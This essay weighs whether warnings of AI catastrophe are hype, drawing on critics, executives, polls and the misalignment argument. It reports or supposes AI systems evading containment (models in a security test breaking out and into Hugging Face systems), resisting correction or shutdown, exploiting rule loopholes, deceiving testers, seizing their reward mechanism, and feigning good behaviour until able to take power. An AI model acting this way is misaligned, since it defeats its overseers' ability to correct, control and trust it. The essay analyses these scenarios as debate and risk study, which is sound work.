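# Whether concern about AI catastrophe is mainly hype, and who carries the burden of proof

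## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Many of the people who build and sell the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems say that AI could kill everyone. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, filed papers with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to offer shares to the public. Ortutay reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) that 93 of the filing's 335 pages describe risks to investors, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in the rival company SpaceX's filing. Anthropic's list includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). US law requires companies to disclose such risks, and lawyers have good reason to list too many, so the passage is weak evidence of what anyone at Anthropic believes.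 But the founders also wrote to prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers, so they present investing partly as a chance to help reduce those dangers.

Critics think talk of catastrophe mostly advertises AI and shields the companies that make it, because it presents the technology as very powerful and its developers as responsible. Others answer that the danger is real, and that the developers do fear it but carry on because they expect somebody worse to build powerful AI first. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, gave roughly that account in a personal capacity, citing commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Some who take this side also say that whoever dismisses the danger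 must show that the world can safely ignore it.

### The quarrel since 2023

Fear of AI catastrophe predates the dispute over whether it is hype. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, points to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The dispute took its present form in 2023, after chatbots had made AI a mass product. In March of that year, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". They warned of "profound risks to society and humanity", a phrase quoted in Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), and asked for a six-month halt to work on anything more powerful than OpenAI's model GPT-4. No such halt had begun by the end of May.

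On May 30, 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a much shorter text, a single sentence of 22 words. The signatories named in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) asked that reducing the risk of extinction from AI be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award for computer science, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but the online post *Statement on AI Extinction* points out that none from Meta did. The organizers kept the sentence short on purpose because, as they explained in a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. Such a short statement was easy to sign, but it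 committed the signatories to very little. They gave no probability or date, and they did not say how extinction would come about or what anyone should do.

The critics replied the same day. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in an interview for PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, and said that such talk distracts the public and regulators from harm AI is already doing. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the executives to a man shouting "hold me back!" and said they were bluffing. Yet he summed up his view for the magazine by writing, "They mean well. Most of them." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, saw the statement as a "coming out" by people who had until then kept their worries private.

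The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, said he was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry must "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces Altman's reply.

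Most of these arguments were not new, but circumstances had changed in ways that helped both sides. Critics could point to the far larger sums of money involved, as both companies were preparing share offerings at reported valuations above $1 trillion. Those who warned of catastrophe could cite incidents such as one in July, when OpenAI models undergoing a security test got around the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into systems of the AI start-up Hugging Face. In Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, several security specialists took a position between the two camps. They said that break-ins of this kind call for better security and tighter oversight, but would not predict much beyond that.

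### Four questions that people run together

The dispute involves four questions: whether the danger is real, whether the people who warn of it believe what they say, whether they gain by saying it, and who has to prove what. Both sides switch between these questions, often within a paragraph, though different things settle each one. Whether the danger is real depends on AI systems and the safeguards around them. Sincerity is a fact about a speaker's mind. Whether speakers gain from a warning depends on how investors, customers and legislators react to it. Who has to prove what depends on the rules of the argument, which no finding about AI can settle by itself.

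Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that the roof will not last the winter. The roofer would profit from the repair, but the roof may still be rotten. A neighbor with nothing to sell may sincerely give the same warning because he mistook an old water stain for rot. Whether a warning is self-serving or sincere therefore doesn't settle whether it is true. The roofer's interest is a good reason to give his word little weight, but it is no reason to think the roof is sound. It leaves the homeowner where he was before the roofer spoke, still needing someone to inspect the roof.

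Some of the better critics of the AI companies keep these things apart. Serazio, a professor of communication, thinks the risks can be real while talk of them remains part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Richard Seymour, writing in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), accepts that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, but thinks they are wrong and that their error suits the industry. Coxon had insisted in his post that "This is not a marketing stunt", which answers a charge of insincerity but does not address Seymour's objection.

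### Hype, catastrophe and urgency

Hype consists of claims that exaggerate what a technology can do, whether or not the speaker believes them. Scholars have proposed narrower definitions. In *Ask Me Anything!*, a study of how chatbots became famous, Bareis treats hype as a social process in which people stage and circulate an "opportunistically exaggerated" future. He compares those who drive it with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, who, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether what he says is true. That comparison may fit some executives, but the wider definition is more useful because much of the dispute is about people who care a great deal about the truth and still overestimate the technology.

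Under both definitions, a claim counts as hype only if it is inflated. An accurate warning that lifts a company's share price is not hype, though it may be good advertising. A critic who calls a warning hype is therefore taking a position on how powerful and how dangerous AI is. So is a critic who uses "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts and spreads a technology's inflated claims by warning about them.

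A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of major institutions. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues show in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that writers on both sides blur the two. They find that Bengio uses "catastrophic risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms, and that critics move just as loosely between kinds of harm. They prefer to reserve "existential" for extinction, because extinction dominates the debate, while the philosopher Toby Ord also counts a permanent collapse of civilization or a dystopia with no way out. The distinction matters because showing that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction does not show that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe from which humanity would recover, such as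 an engineered pandemic that killed a hundred million people.

Swoboda and colleagues describe two ways AI might cause a catastrophe. The first is misuse, with which they group accidents. AI could help people without expert knowledge make a biological or chemical weapon, or help experts make a worse one. In a 2022 experiment that they cite, researchers took a system built to design medicines and had it generate thousands of possible chemical warfare agents, some of them potentially deadlier than known ones, though someone would still have to make them. The second is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend. Designers find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so the system may end up with a somewhat different goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and acquires resources, which gives the system a reason to resist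 correction. Such a system could reach superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. By then people could probably not stop it. The misuse argument depends on none of these steps and does not require an AI with its own aims, so a critic who rejects the misalignment argument, as Seymour does on the ground that language models have no real goals, still has to address misuse.

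How urgent a danger is depends on how soon the harm could come and how long the precautions take. A danger twenty years away is urgent if the remedy needs twenty-five. The organizers' preamble to the 2023 statement mentions "important and urgent risks", but the sentence people signed doesn't include a date. Later warnings include different timeframes. Coxon wrote that AI developers think the technology could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which leaves about four years, while Hubinger's estimate covers ten. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the whole internet.

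Amodei's record shows that someone can accept one of the two claims without the other. He signed the extinction statement in May 2023, but he now says the pause letter, published two months earlier, was premature. As Brittney Ball reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), he argues that the models of 2023 could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment would have taught researchers little. He wants a slower pace now because AI has begun to help build its successors and because of what happened at Hugging Face. His position is consistent, though one can think it convenient, because his company spent the intervening years catching up with OpenAI.

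### What the public thinks

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked US adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Seventy-three percent were concerned, 38 percent very and 35 percent somewhat. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is probably right, but people can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely, so the figure doesn't measure how large they think the risk is. Fifty-two percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

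In the same poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Since 73 percent were worried about human survival, at least 47 percent had that worry and also distrusted the executives who warn about the danger. Many people therefore already judge the danger separately from the credibility of those executives.

The alarm of September also made little difference to general attitudes. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55 percent in March. Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI makes people more concerned than excited. The share who say it does rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and was 52 percent again in June 2026. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent hold that view.

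### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence. If the side that bears it supplies none, the other side's view stands by default. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. In court, a prosecutor and a person suing a neighbor both bear the burden, but the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the person suing usually only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

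People in the AI dispute seldom say which of the two they are arguing about. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) complains that Coxon offered no evidence that AI will wipe out humanity. He also says there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement. He puts the burden of proof on those who warn and treats safety as the default. But a few weeks earlier, Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement was under way across the industry, including at Anthropic. Jones may reasonably refuse to take a chief executive's word for it, but then his complaint is that the evidence is too weak, and he should give readers some idea of what would be strong enough.

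Others put the burden of proof on the companies developing AI. Nobody has proved that AI will cause a catastrophe or that it will not, and Hubinger says that his own company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Whether this uncertainty counts against going ahead depends on who carries the burden. Quinnipiac's respondents mostly wanted the companies to carry it. Eighty-six percent would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down, and 30 percent would have them stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

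## The view that warnings of AI catastrophe work as hype

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, published "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype" in 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT came out. He was complaining about critics of technology rather than the people who sell it. He defined criti-hype, in words quoted by Jacobin, as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype." Such critics accept the promised scale of a technology's effects but predict harm instead of benefit. Vice discussed the idea in a podcast about AI doom, named social media and biogenetics as other technologies that attract such criticism, and admitted that its own technology desk was often fond of it.

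Vinsel also objects to what these critics neglect. In his 2024 essay *Start Where the Pain Is*, he says that academics who publicly deplore the harms of technology often study whatever is newest, even though few people use it yet and it isn't hurting anyone. That complaint still fits research on superintelligence, which nobody has built, but it no longer fits research on chatbots now that AI has become a mass product.

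Writers now use the word differently. Jones applies it to the companies' own "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". This is a more serious accusation than saying that an outside critic believed inflated claims and repeated them, because insiders may profit from repeating such claims.

### How a warning could advertise a product

To take seriously a warning that AI could kill everyone, listeners must assume that AI can, or soon will, outwit the people who try to stop it. The speaker seldom argues for this assumption, because the warning is about AI's danger and its power is treated as background. An opponent who replies that engineers will keep AI under control has accepted the same assumption.

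Seymour thinks that stories about AI extinction shift between two senses of the word "goal". Engineers say that a language model has the goal of predicting text, which is a convenient way to describe what its training makes it do. In the extinction stories, he argues, the goal becomes a cause inside the machine that can produce further goals, such as staying switched on. He is right that the two senses differ, but the difference may matter less than he supposes, since a chess program with no desire to win will still capture a queen that its opponent leaves undefended.

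Journalists then repeat the warning. Hubinger's post putting the chance of extinction above 10 percent had 37.2 million views when Gary Marcus reproduced it in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Ball recounts with some dismay that when Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* the figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered "Wow. Oh my god." Ball complains that reporters assume the people who build a technology must know best what it will do. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, accepts that such people can report what their colleagues believe. But he sees little reason to treat them as experts on how the world works, including on questions outside machine learning such as how a war between people and machines would go.

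Fortune (2026) describes how ideas that once sounded fringe come to seem sensible as people repeat them. For years, talk of extinction circulated mostly among AI researchers and on the forums of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. By September 2026, senators as far apart politically as Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz had taken it up. Once the claim seems respectable, an investor or customer can conclude that a technology able to wipe out civilization "can surely handle some work emails", as Serazio jokes.

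That last inference is the doubtful one. The warnings mostly concern systems that do not exist yet, while customers buy the ones that do, and a system could be dangerous without being useful to them. The audience may also draw a different conclusion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Few passengers would conclude that the aircraft were well engineered. According to Axios, people inside the laboratories can use such a number as shorthand for great uncertainty, but people outside increasingly hear a safety alarm. Jones thinks that constant alarms have left the public unsure what to believe. If he is right, the warnings are damaging the companies' credibility, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people now take the power of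 AI for granted.

Critics use this mechanism to support four charges: that executives do not believe their own warnings, that the warnings sell AI whether or not anyone believes them, that they distract from present harms, and that they lead to rules that shut out competitors. Evidence for one charge may not support the others.

### The charge that executives are bluffing

Few critics make this charge without reservation. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that monitors automated decision-making, comes closest. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), he accuses AI companies of duplicity. His main evidence is that Musk and some other executives signed the pause letter of March 2023 and none of them paused. He also says Musk had used a similar trick in 2013, by promoting the hyperloop, a capsule transport system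 that existed only in theory, to derail a planned high-speed railway in California.

This is some evidence about Musk, but much less about Altman and Amodei, who did not sign the pause letter. The letter also called for every laboratory to stop at the same time, so a signatory who kept working while his competitors did was not breaking a promise. Kayser-Bril seems unsure how much planning to allege. He raises the possibility of a secret meeting in spring 2023, but says it is more likely that the executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

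The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls such warnings "doom trolling" and compares AI companies with other manufacturers. He imagines Ford announcing in a glossy report that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist. Nobody would accept this from Ford. The comparison is a good one because any company could plead that its competitors are worse, but it is imperfect. A recall would end the danger from Ford's trucks, whereas an AI developer that stopped work alone would leave its competitors' systems as dangerous as before. The analogy does suggest that executives who believe their warnings owe the public an explanation of why they carry on, though it doesn't show that they lack one.

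Others accept that the people giving these warnings may be sincere. A New Lines Magazine article discusses talk of an AI apocalypse by Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It says a cynic could see this talk as an easy way for them to look like futurist gurus, but adds that "they might actually believe it". Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark that he knew many signatories of the 2023 extinction statement and thought most of them were genuinely worried. Marcus says much the same about staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

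Ball explains how the warnings could be hype even if the people giving them aren't lying. In his view, Silicon Valley spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and did it so well that its leaders now believe it. He thinks they see AI as so dangerous because they believe their own genius produced it. If he is right, evidence that they are sincere would not clear them of spreading hype, because hype includes inflated claims that the speaker believes.

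### The charge that the warnings sell AI anyway

Most of the critics who wrote in autumn 2026 rest their case on the charge that warnings of AI catastrophe work as hype. This is harder to dismiss than the charge of bluffing because it doesn't depend on what the people giving the warnings believe. Serazio argues from the money involved. AI is extremely expensive to build and its business model is still speculative, so companies that want to be the most valuable in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history. "What else would all that capital be paying for?" he asks. A technology that could cause extinction would be that powerful.

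Serazio's own research complicates this argument. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they dwell on efficiency and on empowering entrepreneurs. Other commercials he describes show AI organizing a book club, writing a child's fan letter or helping with a eulogy. In their own advertising, then, companies sell convenience. Serazio could answer that the warnings reach investors, who want to hear about power in a way that consumers do not. In that case, evidence about consumers will not settle whether the warnings work as hype.

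Seymour's argument is more historical. He says OpenAI was founded in 2015 partly out of fear of extinction, as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Amodei, who had made similar warnings, later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Both times, people who feared the technology decided it would be safer in their own hands, and the industry gained another developer. As Seymour puts it, "The risk is the justification." This is perhaps the best evidence that alarm has helped the industry grow, and it holds even if every founder was honest. It shows that fear gave people a reason to build AI, but it is little evidence of whether fear gave investors a reason to invest.

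Calo, who wrote that "Doomsaying is great marketing", points to the fear of being left behind. A business that hears AI might end the human race may also hear that its competitors are about to acquire something extraordinary. Governments may likewise conclude that they must not let China get there first by investing too little or regulating too much. Unlike the email joke, this explains how a frightening message could increase demand, because buyers in a race can dread a product and still want it before their competitors have it.

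Marcus makes the boldest claim about effects, which is that a decade of "Doomer" talk has on balance made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. He believes each new alarm leads venture capitalists to "toss in billions more", and he considers the resulting concentration of power a danger in itself. He also blames the independent campaigners, who have nothing to sell. He estimates that they have received close to a billion dollars, perhaps more, and says that none of the safety research they funded has produced a working solution to the core problem. The lack of a solution is awkward for the campaigners, but it would also be expected if the problem were real and very hard. Marcus does not compare what venture capitalists invested after alarms with what they would have invested anyway. AI systems were improving quickly at the time, and investors would have noticed that without a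 warning.

Some critics think the money also inflates the fear. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that that year's speculative boom made the extinction thesis look more credible, and that the thesis mainly serves to distract from surveillance and the concentration of computing power. It cites the record from 2023 to 2025, in which it finds no sustained recursive self-improvement and no misalignment that was both lethal and intractable. Amodei has since said that recursive self-improvement is under way, so this part of the case needs updating, whether or not one believes him. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in *The AI Con*. Their publisher's summary describes the fear that computers will outdo people at everything as a symptom of corporate hype, which companies use to justify data theft and the replacement of meaningful work.

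### The charge that the warnings distract from present harms

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), a reply that discusses who bears the burden of proof, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, weakens the case for regulating companies and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. In March, Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and three co-authors had made a similar complaint about the pause letter, saying that it dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored the people AI was already harming.

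Calo argues that a company might prefer to focus on the distant danger because fixing biased or unreliable systems, protecting privacy and cutting energy use all cost money, which shareholders dislike. He predicted that reducing the risk of extinction would mean vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic computer science laboratories. He answers the objection that a society can attend to both by arguing that money and attention are finite, and he treats the 2023 statement's call for "priority" as an admission of this.

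His prediction holds only if the measures for preventing extinction stay cheap for the companies. Many of the people who fear extinction want a halt to training larger models, which would cost the companies far more than an audit for bias. A warning therefore works best as a distraction when it makes no specific demands, as was the case with the 2023 statement.

Kayser-Bril contrasts AI executives, who announce that their product might destroy civilization, with industries that play down the harm they cause. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the scientific findings against smoking. They chose to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly, and for decades they used the remaining doubt to argue that the evidence did not justify regulation. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril reports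 that experts for Meta and YouTube argued the same way in March 2026, when the companies faced accusations of designing addictive products. Even the nuclear industry, which has caused real catastrophes, has always played them down.

This contrast could be evidence that the executives mean it, since companies rarely volunteer bad news about what they sell. Kayser-Bril draws the opposite conclusion because he thinks doubt and alarm both serve to delay rules about harm that is already happening. A difference in legal liability supports his case. Cigarette companies had to dispute the link to lung cancer because smokers could sue over it, whereas an AI company can admit to a danger of extinction without paying anyone, since nobody can sue over an extinction that has not happened.

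He also points to a sequence of events. A 2016 US government document and a 2021 European Commission document discuss the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months after that, he says, she pushed to water down much of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. This sequence fits his account but does not prove it. The Act adopted in 2024 also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Commission's 2021 draft did not include this duty, and alarm about catastrophe may have helped to add it.

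Two articles from September 2026 extend the charge. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argues that the threat of apocalypse misdirects the industry's opponents as well as its regulators. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), focuses more on users. He argues that exaggerated accounts of what AI can do have encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready, and make those who don't know the technology more likely to accept its mistakes. On his view, hype causes some present harm as well as diverting attention from it.

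### The charge that the warnings shut out competitors

Critics on the right and among start-up investors complain of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) made this case in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He wrote that AI is "controlled by people, like any other technology", and divided those who call for regulation into Baptists and bootleggers. During Prohibition, Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it wicked, and bootleggers because the ban let them sell illegal liquor at a high price. In Andreessen's analogy, the Baptists believe that AI is dangerous, while the bootleggers would profit from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023).

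Andreessen explained how this would work in an interview described by Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*. Rules oblige a company to hire lawyers, policy staff and former officials, and to work through compliance checklists. A large company can spread those costs over much more revenue than a start-up can, so it may gain from the rules even though it also has to follow them. Developers who give their models away as open source are even worse off, because they may have no revenue. Andreessen cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, as a precedent. He says that lawyers and lobbyists for the banks wrote much of it, and that the same banks still dominate Wall Street. He found it telling that AI executives were asking Congress for regulation, when companies usually fight it. His firm would not say which "big companies"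 he meant.

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held it "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a long rebuttal a week later. The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm had put money into Anthropic, also defended the company and called it "one of the good guys" (Fortune, 2025).

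The accusers have financial interests too. Andreessen's firm backs start-ups that would have to pay for compliance, and in 2023 he sat on the board of Meta, which was giving its models away. Sacks is also a venture capitalist. If a financial interest is a reason to discount the warnings, it is also a reason to discount the charge of regulatory capture.

The left-wing and right-wing versions also contradict each other. Calo and Kayser-Bril think talk of extinction weakens regulation, while Andreessen and Sacks think it leads to more. People who call the warnings hype often cite all four as though they agreed. Both accounts can be true only if they apply to different rules. For example, warnings might help a state pass safety requirements for the largest models while a bill against discrimination by hiring software fails in committee. Anyone who uses both accounts therefore has to say which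 rules the warnings blocked and which they led to. Otherwise they could treat any outcome as support for the theory, taking a weak law as evidence that the alarm was a distraction and a strict law as evidence that it was a plot against start-ups.

### What each charge predicts

If executives are bluffing, they should sound calmer in private than in public. Emails and internal plans that come out in lawsuits would show them treating extinction as a talking point, and they would warn less once the warnings stopped being useful. Coxon described the reverse in his resignation post, writing that many executives and senior researchers moderate their language for the press and express fear among themselves. This is one man's testimony, but it bears directly on whether executives' private views match their public warnings.

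Whether the warnings sell AI can be tested by what investors and customers do, whatever the people giving the warnings privately believe. If the warnings do sell AI, developers that warn loudly should raise money on better terms than equally capable developers that don't warn, such as Meta in 2023. Investors should also mention the danger when they explain what attracted them. If they instead treat it mainly as a liability that could bring lawsuits or a government shutdown, that would count against the charge. A rise in investment after a warning would be weak evidence, because warnings tend to follow new and more capable models, which attract money anyway.

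If the warnings distract from present harms, we should expect reporting on discrimination, surveillance and faulty systems to shrink as reporting on extinction grows, and legislators who take up extinction to drop or weaken measures against those harms. More specifically, Kayser-Bril's account implies that where people can already sue AI companies, over copyright or a chatbot's harm to a user, the companies will argue that the evidence is weak, just as cigarette companies did.

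If big developers aim to shut out competitors, they should lobby for rules with high fixed costs, such as a license that everyone must hold, and resist exemptions for small companies and open-source projects. Start-ups should become rarer where such rules apply. Andreessen's theory would not easily explain a large developer that backed a law binding only the largest developers, itself included, or one that spent its lobbying budget opposing all rules.

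## The view that the danger is real whoever profits from the warning

None of those tests would show whether AI is dangerous, because a company can use a real danger to sell its products. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. They answer the hype charge in the book's online supplement, on the page *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, where they write that questions about executives' motives "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave."

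Yudkowsky and Soares accuse some AI executives of telling different audiences different things, and they do not ask readers to trust the executives. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, disinformation and other nearer problems, but not that threat. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the laboratories routinely play the danger down. Altman's testimony is weak support for this, since he signed the extinction statement two weeks later.

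Their answer refutes anyone who infers from the companies' motives that AI is safe. It does not answer Marcus or Seymour, who also make arguments about the machines themselves. Nor does it give evidence that the machines are dangerous; for that, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the argument about misalignment.

### A concern older than the companies

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine that could redesign itself better than its engineers could. Good called such a machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Bostrom turned the idea into a book-length argument in 2014. Lawfare places Yudkowsky and Soares in a line of authors that starts with him and includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who published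 *Human Compatible* in 2019. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, the story told in most of Yudkowsky and Soares's book took shape on mailing lists and group blogs, mainly between 2005 and 2008, before DeepMind or OpenAI existed.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that they told Altman and Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that the plan seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They say they advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to build ever larger models.

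These dates rule out the idea that AI companies invented the fear to sell chatbots, but they do not show that the fear is correct. People often argue that the danger is more credible because executives and independent campaigners agree about extinction. The dates weaken that argument. Some founders of the companies had read or heard these warnings, so the two groups may be repeating one line of reasoning rather than confirming each other.

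### The argument in four premises

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) gives the most confident version of the argument. Yoshua Bengio gives a more cautious one in a 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Both rest on roughly these premises:

1. AI will come to exceed humans at the tasks that confer power, such as science, engineering and strategy.
2. Present training methods do not reliably fix what a system aims at.
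3. Many different aims would give a system a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. A system that exceeded humans in this way and acted against them could prevail.

MIRI cites the board game Go to support its claim that AI will overtake people. Within about a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. MIRI also compares computer hardware with the brain. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can enlarge a system by connecting more processors, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the size of the human brain. Bengio adds that AI need not match every human ability. If a company trained one system as good as the best AI researchers, it could run hundreds of thousands of copies and have them work on the abilities still missing.

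The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. He rejects the idea that intelligence is a quantity that rises from animals through people to superintelligence. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that models which improve at one skill tend to improve at many others. He notes that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. He says that progress will level off eventually, but that nobody has a good argument that it will do so just below the human level.

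Alexander has the stronger argument here, though Pinker identifies the premise's weak point in his remark about experiment. In Go or mathematics, a system can learn quickly and for certain whether an attempt worked. Someone designing a weapon or trying to win over a general waits longer to find out and may not get a second try. AI could therefore be far better than people at proofs for some time before it surpassed them at politics or war.

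The premise about training starts from the fact that developers do not write a system's aims into it. They choose a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behavior scores well, and many different aims could produce the same good behavior. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which favored people who passed on their genes. People evolved a taste for sweet and fatty food, which served that end until the invention of junk food. Developers now commonly train models on answers that human raters prefer, and MIRI expects this to fail once the work is too difficult for the raters to judge. OpenAI wrote in July 2023 that it had no solution for steering a superintelligence, and ten months later it disbanded the team it had set up to find one.

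Bengio describes a related problem with giving a system both a goal and a safety rule in ordinary language. Nothing goes wrong if the system can easily satisfy both, but if they conflict, it will search for actions that reach the goal while following only the letter of the rule, much as a company's lawyers search for loopholes. A more capable system would find more loopholes, and people might not get many chances to fix the rule.

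The argument is weakest where it moves from "not reliably" to "almost certainly not", because an unreliable method can still work. Developers can also test a model, partly inspect it and train it again, whereas natural selection could not examine a human brain or foresee junk food. MIRI answers that good behavior in tests proves little, because a system with harmful aims would also have reason to behave well until it had a real chance of taking power. That may be true, and experiments in which models deceived their testers lend it some support. But it also means that almost no good behavior could count as evidence against the premise, which is a reason to avoid extreme confidence in it. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is possible in principle to build AI that does what people intend, but not soon or in a rush.

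MIRI explains the third premise with the chess program Stockfish, which takes pieces and restricts its opponent's choices because doing so helps it win, without hating anyone. A system can behave this way in the wider world without human-like desires if it keeps adjusting its actions to bring about some outcome. People who try to change its aim are then obstacles, just like people who try to switch it off. Bengio thinks a few people might deliberately give AI the goal of preserving itself. He also describes a system that takes control of the mechanism that issues its rewards and then has to stop people from taking it back.

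AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* objects that "goal-directedness" is a vague concept. Customers want systems that finish long projects, and a system could do that without the "zealous drive to control the universe" that the argument for AI risk needs. Stockfish supports this objection about as well as it supports MIRI's position, since it plays relentlessly to win but has never tried to acquire a faster computer. MIRI could reply that Stockfish has no information about anything except chess, while a system able to run a business would also have information about computers and their uses.

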